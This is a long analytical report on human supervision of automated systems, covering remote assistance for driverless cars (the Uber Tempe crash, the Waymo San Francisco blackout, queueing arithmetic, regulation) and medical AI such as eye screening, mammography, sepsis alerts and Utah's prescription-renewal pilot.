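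Reliable automation can make people worse at catching its failures. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants performed two flight tasks by hand while monitoring an automated system that looked after the engines. They caught about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. When monitoring was their only task, they caught most of the failures. A remote monitor who also answers passengers' calls is therefore likely to miss more failures than one who only monitors.

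Keeping a person's eyes on the road doesn't solve the problem either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people supervised a car on a test track for about half an hour while it drove itself almost perfectly. The car then failed to react to an object in its lane, and 21 of them hit the object even though they could see it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

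None of these experiments tested a professional watching driverless cars from a control room. Training and good alarms might lead to better results. But Mackworth's volunteers had 24 chances an hour to stay in practice, while a good driverless car might go thousands of hours without needing its watcher. Remote monitors could easily do worse than the people in these experiments.

Recent research on remote operators has mostly studied people who are actively driving. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026), 18 people, mostly students, each steered a car-sized vehicle around a 40-metre obstacle course once with ordinary camera views, once with a view from above built from laser measurements, and once with both. They rated the combined display easiest to use, at 77.9 out of 100, and it significantly reduced their completion times.

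The experiment took place in favourable conditions, with no traffic, operators beside the course, and a video link that added at most 25 milliseconds of delay, a tenth of Waymo's overseas latency. It also didn't test whether people stay alert. Kuczma and colleagues mention an earlier study of 150 people who only watched, in which a view from above sometimes made important details harder to spot. A display that helps someone drive may therefore hinder someone who is monitoring, so an organisation should test its screens with people doing the actual job.

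### The Uber crash in Tempe

The best-known failure of human monitoring occurred on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 40 miles an hour with a safety driver behind the wheel. The account below follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

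| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg but doesn't recognise her as a pedestrian |
| About 6 to 1 | The safety driver is looking down, away from the road |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent, but holds back from braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |
| 0.02 | The safety driver takes the steering wheel |

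The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that if she had been paying attention, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages.

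Uber's design depended heavily on the safety driver's attention. The system left emergency braking to her, yet it gave no warning while it struggled to classify Herzberg for more than four seconds. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier. It also recorded its safety drivers on video, but managers seldom checked the recordings.

A remote monitor would have been in a worse position than this driver. Someone in a control room can't feel the car move, sees a delayed picture, and faces no personal danger that might help keep them alert. Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks away from the desk. That may be reasonable for people who answer requests, but nobody could watch an uneventful screen well for that long.

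### What the law requires

Germany has the most detailed rules of the three jurisdictions here. Its Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in regular service since 2021, each with a human "technical supervisor". Shi and colleagues explain that the supervisor is a remote assistant who approves the vehicle's proposed manoeuvre or suggests another, and doesn't have to watch continuously. The vehicle must check each manoeuvre and refuse any that could endanger someone. The supervisor must also be able to switch the driving system off.

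When a vehicle has put itself into a minimal risk condition, a 2022 ordinance also requires the supervisor to investigate and record the cause before the vehicle leaves that state. This could prevent a supervisor from clearing a stopped car without finding out why it stopped. Since December 2025, a separate ordinance has permitted remote driving on public roads for a five-year trial period.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 rules out relying on a remote monitor, because it counts a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. When no responsible person is aboard, a licensed operator must take charge of detecting and responding to problems. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so much of what operators will have to do is still undecided.

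A British regulation requires drivers to have proper control and a full view of the road ahead, and it is uncertain whether a remote driver watching a video screen meets that requirement. In *Remote Driving* (2023), the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended banning remote driving from beyond line of sight unless the vehicle has a safety driver in it or the company has special permission. It also wanted to prohibit driving British vehicles from abroad, where the police couldn't easily enforce the law.

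California regulates remote staff partly by setting their duties to emergency services. Since July 2026, a 2024 statute, AB 1777, has required companies to provide a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and a two-way voice link in each driverless car. The person who answers must understand the car's situation and have the authority to immobilise or move it. Officials can also order a company to direct its fleet away from an area, and the company must comply within two minutes.

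The state's DMV has long required driverless test cars to have a communication link to a trained remote operator, who must hold a licence for that class of vehicle. Its drafts of the rules it adopted in April 2026 treated remote drivers and remote assistants separately. A company planning a service there should check the final text for the training and licence each role requires.

No US federal standard governs remote operation. Senator Edward J. Markey's office says he will introduce a bill covering remote staff's location and qualifications, latency, and reporting. The reporting requirement would probably do the most good, because regulators need to know how often remote staff intervene, and how often they are wrong, before they can set sensible limits on location, qualifications and latency.

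### Matching the role to the time available

An operator can choose among the roles by asking how long the car can safely wait for a remote human to respond in each situation it might face.

| Time the car can safely wait | What a remote person can do |
|---|---|
| Less than about two seconds | Nothing useful, so the car must handle it alone |
| Several seconds, while still driving | Give advice that the car can do without |
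| Several minutes, stopped out of traffic | Assist, or drive it slowly if no advice will free it |
| Several minutes, stopped in a live lane | Assist or drive it slowly, while other staff warn traffic and send a crew |

Remote assistance should be the usual choice because it leaves the fast decisions to the car and gives the person a specific question to answer. Remote driving is worth adding for stuck cars that no suggested path will free, with a low speed limit and an automatic stop if the connection slows. Remote monitoring can give staff an extra chance to notice stranded passengers or a blocked road, but the safety case shouldn't rely on it to prevent a crash.

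On a closed course, the operator can test this arrangement by ignoring requests, cutting the connection halfway through an answer, and having assistants give wrong answers. If the car becomes dangerous when nobody replies, the fallback needs more work. If a wrong answer makes the car dangerous, the operator should change the question or require more evidence before the car acts on the answer. The number of assistants needed depends on how often cars send requests and how many send them at once.

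## Staffing remote supervision and judging when it can shrink

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43. The 70 included the team that deals with crashes and emergency services. The fleet has since grown, and Waymo's November recall covered 4,488 vehicles. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, each would be covering 64.

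Waymo doesn't disclose how often its cars request help, so outsiders can't tell whether that staffing is enough. The request rates in the examples below are therefore illustrative.

### The load on an ordinary day

The average number of busy agents equals the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each request takes. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, they create 25 hours of work every hour, which keeps 25 agents busy on average. A team of 70 would have plenty of spare capacity.

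Requests arrive unevenly, and an agent can't save an idle minute for a busy one. In 1917 the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out what this does to waiting times at telephone exchanges. If N agents are on duty, a of them are busy on average and each request takes a time h, then

average wait = C × h / (N − a)

where C is the chance that a new request finds every agent busy. As a approaches N, C rises towards 1 and N − a shrinks towards zero, so the wait climbs steeply. The table applies the formula to 70 agents, 3,000 cars and requests that average 30 seconds.

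| Requests per car per hour | Share of agents' time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | Almost none |
| 2.4 | 86% | 0.4 seconds |
| 2.6 | 93% | 3 seconds |
| 2.72 | 97% | 11 seconds |
| 2.76 | 99% | 26 seconds |
| 3 | Over 100% | Grows for as long as the rate lasts |

Waiting times stay very short until the team is nearly overwhelmed, so they give managers little warning. The share of agents who are busy is a better warning sign.

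Small teams have longer waits at the same ratio of cars to agents. With 300 cars, seven agents and 2.6 requests per car per hour, the average wait would be 48 seconds instead of three. A new company therefore can't simply copy Waymo's ratio, and a large one loses some of its advantage if it splits its agents by city.

### When many cars ask at once

Erlang's formula assumes that requests arrive independently. A blackout breaks that assumption, because every car in the area meets the same problem.

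Suppose 1,000 cars are on the road in a blackout, each asks for help after every two minutes of driving, and each request takes one minute. The 70 agents handle 70 requests a minute, so each car gets help about once every 14 minutes. It spends two of those minutes driving, one with an agent and the other 11 waiting. At any moment, about 140 cars are moving, 70 are getting help and 790 are stopped, waiting for an agent.

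This happens even though all 70 agents are helping one city, at a ratio of one to 14. Preventing the queue by staffing alone would take about 333 agents.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The company had introduced these checks early in its deployment and hadn't adapted them to its current scale.

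The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some signals are already dark, and the cars cope for several hours |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
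| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests far exceed the usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's emergency hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
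| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to the hotline, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A smaller version of this problem occurred in June 2025, when the city's dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

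Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among the 829 cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., an average of about two per car. People often misreport the number of stops as the number of stalled cars. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, for example, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People retrieved cars by hand in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA. Waymo says that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of traffic.

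The city's count is much lower. It recorded 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stopped Waymo blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. SFMTA believes these records miss many incidents because staff were busy responding to the emergency, and it can't fully separate the harm the cars caused from the harm the blackout caused.

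Reports peaked after Waymo had suspended rides. Stopping new bookings doesn't take cars off the road, and cars heading for a depot or parking space may still have had to cross dark junctions. An operator therefore has to start withdrawing its cars while agents still have time to help them leave.

### Competing explanations

Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman as calling the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The timeline supports him, since 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. But the software depended on the staffing. Waymo had programmed the cars to wait at a junction for a person, and it didn't have enough people for a night when hundreds of cars needed one.

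A poor connection may have made things worse. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, which the cars need to reach a remote assistant. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that poor connections contributed, that the cars rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo managed its queue badly. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, they may spend time on a car that can't move until the one in front does. Waymo hasn't published its request log, which could help show how much each cause mattered.

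Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that its vehicles completed every ride that day. Those vehicles had human drivers using driver assistance, so the comparison mostly shows that a human driver can cross a dark junction.

Outsiders learned these details slowly. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), but claimed the number of stops was confidential. It released that number three weeks later. At a city hearing on 2 March, the company apologised but declined to disclose how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, its ratio of remote staff to cars, or when it would have more capacity. It had published worldwide staffing figures two weeks earlier, but not the number of staff on duty during the blackout.

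### What the regulators did next

The most concrete response came from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and report when their vehicles become immobilised. The rules also let the department limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it.

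The CPUC focused on passengers. In May 2026 its staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams, operational measures and messages to riders. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) found this answer "responsive", meaning that it answered the question, and on 14 August approved an expansion into more of Northern and Southern California. The staff did not report testing whether Waymo's plans would work.

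San Diego's transit agency had protested the expansion, citing the blackout and the danger of cars stopping on its trolley tracks. The staff ruled the protest outside the scope of their review because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, covers exemptions, permits, operating limits, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but not remote staffing. Neither agency appears to have published findings on the blackout.

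### Shortening the queue

Several changes could have reduced the waiting, but each has a drawback. The table applies them one at a time to the example of 1,000 cars and 70 agents.

| Change | Average wait | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 minutes | Blocked streets |
| Cars ask half as often | 9 minutes | Cars make more decisions alone |
| Cars ask a tenth as often | Almost none | Cars make nearly all these decisions alone |
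| Each answer takes 30 seconds | 5 minutes | Hurried agents make more mistakes |
| Twice as many agents | 4 minutes | Wages for people who are usually idle |
| Half as many cars | 4 minutes | Lost rides |
| One answer serves five cars | Seconds | One mistake misdirects five cars |

Halving the number of questions helps little because the agents are still fully occupied, and each car drives for only two more minutes before it rejoins the queue. Cars stop waiting only when the agents have enough time for all the work, so an operator facing a surge this large must cut questions drastically or combine several changes.

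Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context so they ask for confirmation less often. This is probably the cheapest remedy, but removing a safety check requires evidence that the cars rarely needed it. If all 7,000 crossings in December were free of collisions, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one in 2,300 on the collision rate. That is weak support for letting a whole fleet decide alone, especially since a remote assistant had approved an unknown number of those crossings. Waymo could get better evidence from the requests themselves by counting how often the car's own plan was wrong and the assistant corrected it.

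Triage means answering the most urgent request first. It does little to shorten the average wait, but it could have moved the car in front of the ambulance to the head of the queue. Waymo told the city it had added a system of this kind. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype in which a language model scores each car's planned movement from 0 to 10 and writes a short explanation for the operator. The explanation matters because an operator who switches between cars has to work out each new scene from scratch.

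FleetAgent needs only about 40 kilobytes per request, compared with 25 megabytes for raw camera images, which would help on a congested network. But Peng and colleagues trained and tested it on recorded human driving with artificial bad plans added, not on real requests for help. Its scale also gives 5 to a manoeuvre that is safe but inefficient and 10 to an immediate danger, so a stationary car blocking an ambulance could get a middling score because the car's sensors can't detect the patient in danger. An operator's triage rules should therefore include reports from emergency crews as well as data from the cars.

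Shared answers suit facts that are the same for every car, such as "the signals at this junction are dark", but not questions like "is it safe to go now?", whose answers change within seconds. Even a shared fact needs an expiry time, because power may return to some signals before others.

Reserve staff are the most flexible remedy, since they can help with problems nobody foresaw. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The reserve has to start work within minutes, because if requests exceed capacity by 30 a minute, a ten-minute delay leaves 300 cars in the queue. It also needs its own power and network connection, or the same blackout could disable it. Waymo has more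 than 100 specialists on call for major incidents, but hasn't said how many can respond to requests from the cars.

The hotline for emergency crews needs separate staff. Waymo told the city that the surge in assistance requests had also delayed hotline answers, so people had to wait to report the worst of the blockages the surge had caused.

Limiting the fleet is the crudest but most dependable remedy. In the example, 70 agents can keep up with about 210 cars. An operator could run more than that on a normal day if it automatically withdraws cars once, say, 80% of its agents have been busy for five minutes. Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic signals, which should help it act sooner. The alert would be more useful if it covered every kind of request, because an earthquake or smoke may cause the next surge.

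### Why a fixed ratio is a poor rule

A California bill, SB 1246, proposed at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every five passenger vehicles at all times, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A fleet of 3,000 cars would need at least 600 people on duty, who could easily handle the blackout example. But on the ordinary day described earlier, 575 of them would have nothing to do and would struggle to stay alert.

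A fixed ratio also requires as many staff for cars that rarely need help as for cars that often do. A limit on how long a car or an emergency crew may wait, even in the worst event the company should foresee, would let the company choose between better software, more staff and fewer cars. Waymo opposes any such limit for customer support, arguing that response times will vary as fleets grow and cars improve. That objection is reasonable for ordinary passenger queries but weak where a delay can block an ambulance.

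According to another California Legislature analysis, the bill would also require companies to keep records of remote staffing and response times. Those records would help regulators decide whether a limit is needed and where to set it.

### What remote staff cost

The labour cost of remote assistance per mile is

w / (r × v)

where w is the hourly cost of an agent, r is the number of cars per agent, and v is the average distance a car covers per hour, including the hours it is parked. Waymo's 3,000 cars drove just over four million miles a week, so v is about 7.9 miles an hour. The table assumes that an agent costs $30 an hour, as the safety driver did in the earlier example. Waymo's real costs may differ.

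| Cars per agent | Agents on duty for 3,000 cars | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | $3.78 |
| 5 | 600 | 76 cents |
| 43 | 70 | 9 cents |
| 100 | 30 | 4 cents |
| 300 | 10 | 1 cent |

Nearly all of the saving comes from the first few increases in the number of cars per agent. Going from one car per agent to 43 saves $3.69 a mile, while going from 43 to 100 saves only another 5 cents. On these figures, doubling Waymo's staff on duty from 70 to 140 would cost about $18 million a year, or roughly 90 cents a ride. That is a significant expense for a business with thin margins, but it is modest given that Waymo's permit may depend on keeping the streets clear.

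The calculation leaves out the people who answer passengers, staff the hotline, collect stranded cars and work at depots, as well as the work that falls on the public. Smith argues that emergency crews in San Francisco and Austin are effectively subsidising the companies, and at the March hearing Waymo agreed that it relied too much on them to move its disabled cars. A company's reported cost per mile may therefore fall only because firefighters have taken on some of the work.

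### Whether remote supervision is a stopgap

Karpathy told Patel that, in a sense, companies have only moved the person from the car to somewhere passengers can't see them. He said he was guessing about how Waymo's system works.

Waymo's figures rule out the strongest version of this idea, that the cars have hidden drivers. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or at most about 2.9 hours per 1,000 miles. At an average of 20 miles an hour, a car takes 50 hours to drive 1,000 miles. So even if the agents never rested and each helped one car at a time, the cars would be without human help for at least 94% of their driving time.

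That supports the companies' claim that the vehicle drives itself, but only for the driving it does without asking for help. A car that waits at a dark junction until a person replies depends on that person, even if this rarely happens. According to Smith, a system that pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3, where a person has to take over. By that standard, the car's level depends on what it does when nobody answers.

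Koopman and Cummings treat remote operations as part of the safety system. Both want companies whose fleets pass a certain size to meet extra permit requirements showing that they can handle large-scale failures. Koopman called the blackout "a shot across the bow" and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Waymo expects its cars to handle more situations without human help as they improve. These positions are compatible, since the cars can come to need little help with routine questions and still need people in a disaster.

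Requests for routine advice per mile will probably keep falling, but the number of agents may not. If requests per mile halve while the fleet's mileage doubles, the workload stays the same. The remaining requests will also tend to be harder, so they may take longer to answer, and agents will have had less practice with them, which is the problem Bainbridge described. Someone will still have to talk to emergency crews, recover broken cars and decide when to withdraw the fleet, and those jobs could last much longer than routine ones such as confirming that a traffic signal is out.

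### Deciding when to cut staff

Ordinary days are a poor guide to how many agents a company can spare. In the first example, where each of 3,000 cars needs help once an hour, cutting the team from 70 agents to 30 would raise the average wait to only 1.5 seconds. In the blackout example, the same cut would raise the wait from 11 to 30 minutes.

A company that wants to show that its cars depend less on people should publish several measures, because each can mislead when taken alone.

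| Measure | Sign of falling dependence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 miles, by road type and weather | It falls in hard conditions as well as easy ones | Cars may have stopped asking when they should |
| Agent-minutes per 1,000 miles | It falls while the share of wrong answers stays low | Agents may be rushing |
| Stops of over two minutes per 1,000 miles | It stays low even when answers are slow | The company may blame traffic for some stops |
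| What happens when no answer comes | The car continues safely or leaves the traffic lane | The company may test only on quiet roads |
| Cars that people have to move by hand | It falls, including cars moved by police and firefighters | City staff may be too busy to record them |
| Busiest hour of the year, as a share of capacity | It falls as the fleet grows | The year may have had no major emergency |

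The fourth measure matters most for safety. If a car can always get out of the way without an agent's answer, a shortage of agents delays passengers. Otherwise, it can also leave cars blocking ambulances, and the company shouldn't reduce its staff however few requests it receives.

Before cutting staff, the operator can scale up the request log from its worst day to match the present fleet and replay it against the smaller team. The scaling makes a large difference. With 1,500 cars in the blackout instead of 1,000, each car would wait 18 minutes per request if 70 agents were on duty. The replay should also include a few failures that didn't happen that day, such as a slow network or the loss of one assistance centre.

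SFMTA wants companies to rehearse their emergency plans with city agencies, on paper and where necessary on the road, and to update the plans whenever a fleet or service area grows. An operator could run one of these rehearsals with the smaller team it is considering, while the agents it plans to release are still on call. If cars block a junction or an emergency call goes unanswered for more than 30 seconds, those agents can return to work the same day.

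## Applying the method in medicine and aviation

Anyone deciding whether to trust a driverless taxi, a program that renews prescriptions or an airliner with one pilot needs to know which error is irreversible, how soon it shows, what the fallback is, and who supervises the system and from where. These questions apply to all three, even though they have little in common technically.

| System | Error nobody can undo | When it shows | Fallback | Supervisor |
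|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening for people with diabetes | Blindness after a missed case | Months or years | Refer the patient to a specialist | Nobody checks each result |
| Prescription renewal | Harm from a drug that no longer suits the patient | Days to years | Pass the request to a doctor | A doctor working remotely |
| Mammogram reading | A cancer found too late to cure | Months or years | A second radiologist reads the scan | A radiologist at the screening centre |
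| Sepsis alert | Death after late treatment | Hours | Ordinary care | Ward staff |
| Airliner with fewer pilots | A crash | Seconds to minutes | Keep flying, then land | One pilot in the cockpit |
| Delivery drone | A collision, or a fall onto someone | Seconds | Fly back or land nearby | One person on the ground for many drones |

AI systems differ more in the evidence required before use than in the danger they pose. The eye-screening software had to meet performance thresholds set in advance, while hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis alert with very little independent testing.

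### Screening eyes without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, and this damage can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for the damage in photographs and gives a result without a doctor reading them. The result is a referral to a specialist, a recommendation to repeat the test in 12 months, or a notice that the photographs are too poor to judge.

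Michael Abràmoff and colleagues ran the trial behind that decision, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). They enrolled 900 people at ten clinics and compared the software's results with those of an independent reading centre that had better images.

| Measure | Pass mark | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
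| Share of patients with more than mild disease that it detected | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Share of other patients that it cleared | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The software passed on both measures, although the first interval extends below 85%, so the true detection rate could be slightly under the pass mark.

The software also missed about one case in eight. That is tolerable mainly because the disease usually advances slowly and the patient is tested again in a year. If errors on the two tests were independent, the software would miss the same case twice only about 1.6% of the time, but a case it misses once may well be missed again. The FDA's limits on use reflect the same concern. They exclude pregnant women, for example, because the disease can advance quickly during pregnancy.

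How often a positive result is correct depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. About 24% of people in the trial had more than mild disease, so roughly three in four positive results would be correct. If the same software were used in a clinic where only 5% have it, about one in three positive results would be correct, and the unnecessary referrals could delay treatment for people who need it.

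The product is now called LumineticsCore, and the FDA has cleared rivals from Eyenuk and AEYE Health. Use grew slowly at first. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Kevin Wu and colleagues found about 15,000 US insurance claims for AI eye screening up to mid-2023, although tens of millions of Americans have diabetes.

The best argument for wider use is that many patients get no eye exam. Risa Wolf and colleagues studied 164 young people with diabetes in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024). Everyone assigned to an AI exam at their diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. For the other 78%, the realistic alternative to an AI exam is no exam, and software that misses one case in eight is much better than that.

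### Helping radiologists read mammograms

In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, software advised radiologists, who still made every decision. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the trial, the software scored each scan's risk, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had the usual double reading.

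The number of interval cancers took the longest to obtain. These are cancers that screening doesn't find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, January 2026) reported the number. The table also includes the trial's earlier count of cancers found at screening.

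| Result | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

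ecancer describes the interval-cancer result as a 12% reduction, but chance could easily explain a difference of 11 cases. The counts are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse than double reading, and they narrowly succeeded.

The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the two years afterward. If all 76 would otherwise have appeared in that time, the number of these interval cancers should have fallen to about 17. Most of the 76 were therefore probably growing too slowly to appear that soon. The next screening might have caught some of them in time, and others might never have caused harm. Results from later rounds should help distinguish the two groups.

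The trial supports replacing the second radiologist for most scans, but it provides no evidence about removing both. A radiologist with software is also not the same as two independent readers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced readers rated about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 45% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were about 80% and 20%. The test used only 50 scans, and radiologists may be more careful with real patients, but it suggests that a reviewer can agree with the software most of the time and still catch few of its errors.

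### A sepsis alert in a new hospital

Epic's sepsis tool also only gave advice, and it missed two thirds of cases. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured the chance that the tool gave a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%.

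An alert is useful only if it catches cases that staff would otherwise miss or treat late. The tool raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Among the 2,552 stays with sepsis, it identified 183 in which the patient hadn't received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. Staff who see that many alerts soon learn to ignore them.

Epic revised the tool in 2022. The health news site STAT reported that the new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more standard definition of sepsis, and that Epic now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Since January 2025, US rules have required makers of certified health-record software to tell hospitals how they developed and tested such tools, but in December 2025 the health department proposed dropping that requirement. The FDA authorised an AI sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis,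 in April 2024.

Better inputs don't guarantee an earlier warning. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues tested Epic's original tool on about 77,000 hospital stays. The tool reached 62% on the same measure when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before doctors acted on their own suspicions, it did about as well as guessing. A hospital can check whether an alert gives an early warning by running it silently on its own patients, as a car company runs software in the background, and counting only the warnings that come before staff suspect sepsis.

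### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Since January 2026, software from Doctronic has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions in Utah. The state waived its requirement for a licensed prescriber, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The software therefore went into use without the kind of trial the FDA had demanded for eye screening.

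Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, describes how software renews a prescription. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a newer prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. It then renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The approximately 190 permitted drugs range from vitamin C to the blood thinner apixaban.

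Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor, which makes this a better fallback than many. The agreement's one weak spot is that if the software can't match a patient to the prescription, it gives them an email address for technical support. Someone about to run out of apixaban could have a stroke while waiting for a reply.

Doctors review less as each pilot progresses. The table includes two pilots that Utah approved later, one from Legion for psychiatric drugs and one from Nolla Health for first-time acne prescriptions.

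| Pilot | Doctor reviews before issue | Doctor reviews after issue | Later checks | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% of renewals a month | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month | No published figure |

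Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended. They warned that refills without a proper assessment could leave patients on poor treatment for months or years. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That reason holds only for the first phase. The American College of Physicians (ACP) wants independently validated evidence before any move to autonomous renewal, and the state has since brought in outside evaluators.

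### What the doctors' agreement can show

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of them approved the renewal.

The 97% figure is biased upward because second opinions were sought only after a disagreement, so they could raise the figure but not lower it. A fairer check would also send some approved renewals to a second doctor, who might reject them.

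Even the 91% would fall short of Legion's 98% requirement. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation notes that doctors agree with the software about as often as they agree with each other. If so, a system could reach 98% only with reviewers who were unusually lenient or deferred to it. A limit on disagreements that could have led to serious harm would make more sense. Utah already has the disagreements graded for risk, and its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page puts them between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

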